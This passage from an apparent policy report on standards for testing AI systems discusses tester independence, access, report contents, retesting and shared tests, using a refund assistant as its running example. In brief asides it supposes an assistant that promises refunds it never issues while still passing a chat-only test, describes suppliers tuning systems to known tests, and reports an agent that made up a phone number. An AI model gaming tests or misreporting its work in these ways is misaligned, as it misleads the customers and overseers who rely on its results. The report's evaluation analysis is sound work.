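If nobody tests the system with people, the results may hold only for users who always supply the right details. NIST's ARIA manual and NIST's draft on uplift give guidance on such tests. A standard should require the people in the test to resemble the intended users, including those likely to have the most trouble. The shop's office staff would be easy to recruit, but they know the returns policy better than customers do.

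Even good recruits are only a substitute for real users. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "proxy scenario" for a test that stands in for the real setting under safer or more manageable conditions, as ARIA's television test does. The tester should state what the proxy leaves out.

The standard needs an operational trial because no proxy can show how customers behave when their own money is at stake, or what happens when the order system slows down in December. The EU AI Act has rules for trials before sale and requires monitoring afterwards. The US defence department's rules go further by requiring a trial with ordinary operators, but the department's manual for AI excludes generative systems.

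Requiring a full trial of every AI system would waste money where mistakes do little harm. The OCC framework includes an illustrative method for sorting systems into tiers by risk, and a general standard could use such tiers to decide how much of the trial each system needs. A shop might need only parallel running for an assistant that drafts replies, but also a limited release for one that sends money. The tier should depend on what the system can do. Otherwise, a supplier could avoid the full trial by calling an agent that issues payments a "drafting tool".

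### Who runs the tests, and what they can see

A supplier that tests its own product has reasons to choose easy cases and stop when the results look good. Under the EU AI Act, most suppliers of high-risk systems still assess themselves. Banks face more outside scrutiny, since the OCC framework covers internal audit and "independent challenge". The US armed forces separate tester from supplier most clearly, with a designated agency that runs operational tests.

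A tester needs adequate resources and support as well as formal independence from the supplier. NIST lists these together, and the staff cuts at the Pentagon's test office show why. An office with too few people has to rely on the developer's results even if nobody puts pressure on it. A private testing company faces a different problem if the supplier chooses and pays it, because it may lose customers if it fails too many products. The buyer could choose the tester, or several buyers could share the cost. The contract should also let the tester publish a bad result.

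Outside testers know less about the system than its developers do, so they need access to it. The table shows what testers of the refund assistant would gain from each kind of access.

| Access | What a tester can find out | What the tester still can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's chat window | What the assistant tells customers | Whether it changed the right records |
| A test copy with logs | Its actions, software faults and broken rules | Whether the model trained on similar test cases |
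| The developer's training records | Likely leaks of test questions | How the shop's customers will behave |
| Records of live use | Mistakes with actual customers | Mistakes that nobody checked for |

A standard should specify what access a tester needs to check each claim. A tester who sees only the chat window could give a perfect mark to an assistant that promises every refund but never issues one. A supplier that refuses to share training records could still sell its product, but the report would have to state that the tester could not check whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

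Full access can expose developers' trade secrets and the private information in customers' messages, and it creates another copy of the system that could be stolen. To reduce these risks, testers can do much of this work on the supplier's premises or with names removed. They should also withhold their own test cases from the supplier, which could otherwise tune the system to pass them.

Independent testers needn't repeat every test. The supplier could run 1,000 cases and keep the logs, and the tester could check a random 100 of those cases. If the supplier had marked 3 per cent of the cases wrongly, the tester would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. This would cost less and would catch careless or dishonest marking. It wouldn't reveal a poor choice of cases, so the tester should also add some of its own.

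### What the report should contain

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) draws on seven earlier frameworks to derive 11 candidate categories for describing an evaluation. They range from the evaluation's goals and context to the publication of its results, with separate ones for what it measures, its metrics and how the evaluators ran it. Most AI announcements would provide no information for most of these categories.

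A report on a shared test can be shorter. For AITE, NIST (2026) needs to publish little more than the scores and their uncertainty, because readers can look up the test plan. An organization that builds its own test has no public plan to refer to, so it has to explain much more in its report.

In its TEVV outline, NIST wants evaluators to explain what they could and could not measure, how far the results generalise, which conditions affected them and why they made their main choices. Evaluators should also say how the results are likely to become less applicable over time. ISO/IEC 17025 also calls for a statement that the results relate only to the items tested. A testing standard should also require a list of abandoned runs, discarded cases and earlier attempts, because readers can't otherwise tell whether a result came from the first attempt or was the best of five.

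The main finding for the refund assistant could still fit in a few lines:

> Version 14 of the assistant correctly settled 172 of 200 randomly chosen refund requests under $200 (86 per cent; 95 per cent interval 81 to 90). The requests arrived by chat, in English, in October. The pass mark was 90 per cent, so the assistant failed. This was the second of two attempts. We did not test telephone requests.

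This paragraph is more useful to a buyer than a table of benchmark scores. She can see that the assistant failed, that it would probably fail on a larger sample too, and that the result doesn't apply to her telephone customers. A standard form for this paragraph would also help buyers find the same facts in every supplier's report.

### When to test again

NIST calls test results "time-bound" because a system's surroundings change and some systems keep learning. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that evaluation should be continuous and have a basis in law, rather than consist of one-off technical assessments. A legal basis matters because owners have little to gain from retesting a system that has already passed and might now fail.

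A system that changes every 12 days can't go through a full trial each time, so the standard should match the retest to the change. For the refund assistant, the rules might look like this:

| Trigger | What the shop runs again |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | All stored requests, then a limited release |
| The returns policy changes | Requests that the change affects, and the policy search |
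| The shop starts selling in another country | Tests with customers from that country |
| Mistakes exceed a set limit | A review of the cause, then the tests it points to |
| A year passes without any of these | A new random sample of requests |

The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but exempts changes that the supplier of a learning system planned and had assessed at the start. The exemption is reasonable if the plan is specific enough for a tester to check, such as "the shop will add new product names every month". A plan such as "the model will improve over time" would cover almost any change.

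The limit on mistakes also involves a compromise, because a lower limit detects a rise in errors sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose the assistant normally gets 5 per cent of requests wrong and the shop checks 200 random cases each week. If the shop investigates whenever it finds 20 or more mistakes, it has about a 13 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the error rate doubles to 10 per cent, it has about a 90 per cent chance of noticing within three weeks. With a limit of 18, it would have about the same chance of noticing within two weeks, but the chance of a false alarm in a year would rise to nearly half. A shop that expects its mistakes to be expensive should choose the lower limit and accept the extra investigations.

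### Common tests or common procedures

People who agree on all these elements can still disagree about what to standardise. A standard could prescribe the tests themselves, so that every refund assistant is tested on the same requests, or it could prescribe only the procedure and let each organisation build tests to suit its own use.

In a 2021 draft, NIST wrote that it did not believe a single meaningful evaluation or metric was possible, given the variety of applications and of properties to measure. Its TEVV outline prescribes no particular methods, on the grounds that the field is changing too fast. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents TEVV-Athlon as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests.

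Industry has mostly welcomed this approach. TechNet (2025), a trade association whose members include many AI developers, praised NIST for creating an overarching framework and said its members already use sound testing methods. That may well be true, but companies also have an interest in a standard that lets them keep their current methods.

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit supported by leading AI developers. Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asks for separate, more detailed guidance for advanced general-purpose AI, and for the United States to help harmonise standards internationally. The request for separate guidance addresses a real difficulty. The developer of a general model can't state one use, one group of users or one consequence of error, so it can't complete the first step of a procedure designed for refund assistants.

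Hugging Face (2025), which hosts more than two million public models, objects to the outline's scope, arguing that AI evaluation goes beyond TEVV to include exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. The scope matters if regulators or buyers come to accept only what the standard recognises. The researchers who had an agent publish an iPhone app read its logs and found that it had made up a phone number, which no fixed test would have looked for. A standard should leave room for exploratory testing like this, even though nobody can repeat it exactly.

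The best argument for common tests is that they make comparison possible. Suppose two testing companies follow the same procedure but recruit their own customers and markers, and these differences typically shift a score by 4 points. Each company tests one assistant on 400 requests, and both assistants succeed about 85 per cent of the time. The uncertainty in the difference between their scores is:

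standard error of the difference = √(2(L² + S²))

L is the typical shift between companies, here 4 points, and S is the sampling error, here about 1.8 points. The margin of error on the difference is about 12 points either way. If one company had tested both assistants in the same way, L would drop out and the margin would be about 5 points. Testing four times as many requests at each company would only reduce the margin from 12 points to 11. A buyer who compares two suppliers' separate reports could therefore easily choose the worse product, even if both reports followed the standard.

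Common tests also make it harder for a supplier to pick favourable cases. But once suppliers know the test, they can tune their products for it. In a case outside AI, Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars could detect an official emissions test and reduce emissions during it. Hiding the test data, as in AITE, makes tuning harder but doesn't make the test fit each buyer's use.

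Common procedures, by contrast, let each test fit its use, but the work may turn into paperwork. Marks warns that organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. Auditors want evidence and executives want simple results, so there will be pressure to turn even a flexible framework into a checklist. He draws on his own career, not on data about AI, but the risk is easy to see. A shop could document its objectives, its Events and its four stages without ever testing how its AI system responds to an angry customer.

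Experience in other industries suggests that the choice need not be permanent. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws three lessons from transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals: metrics have to apply to real-world performance, people have to refine them repeatedly, and the field needs established institutions and norms for evaluation. A standard that fixed today's tests for ten years would prevent that refinement. There would also be little to refine if the standard fixed only a procedure and nobody was responsible for comparing results.

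The standard should therefore prescribe common tests for questions that are the same for every buyer, such as how well a model can attack software, and common procedures for the rest, such as whether an assistant handles one shop's refunds correctly. This division would also address much of the Frontier Model Forum's concern, since developers of general models would mainly face common tests, while the companies that deploy those models would test particular uses.

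Testers can make results from operational tests easier to compare by sharing a small set of cases. Suppose every testing company also marks the same 300 saved conversations. If one company passes 90 per cent of them and another passes 82 per cent, the second is stricter by about 8 points, and readers can allow for this when comparing other results. The shared cases wouldn't correct for differences between the people each company recruits. Suppliers couldn't gain by tuning their products for these cases, because the conversations are already on record.

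Whoever adopts a standard should also check whether it works. NIST has published a study of how to measure the effects of AI standards before, during and after their development. One check for a testing standard would be whether several teams, given the same assistant and use case, reach the same decision. A slower but more important check would be whether systems that passed make fewer serious mistakes in use than systems that failed or were untested.
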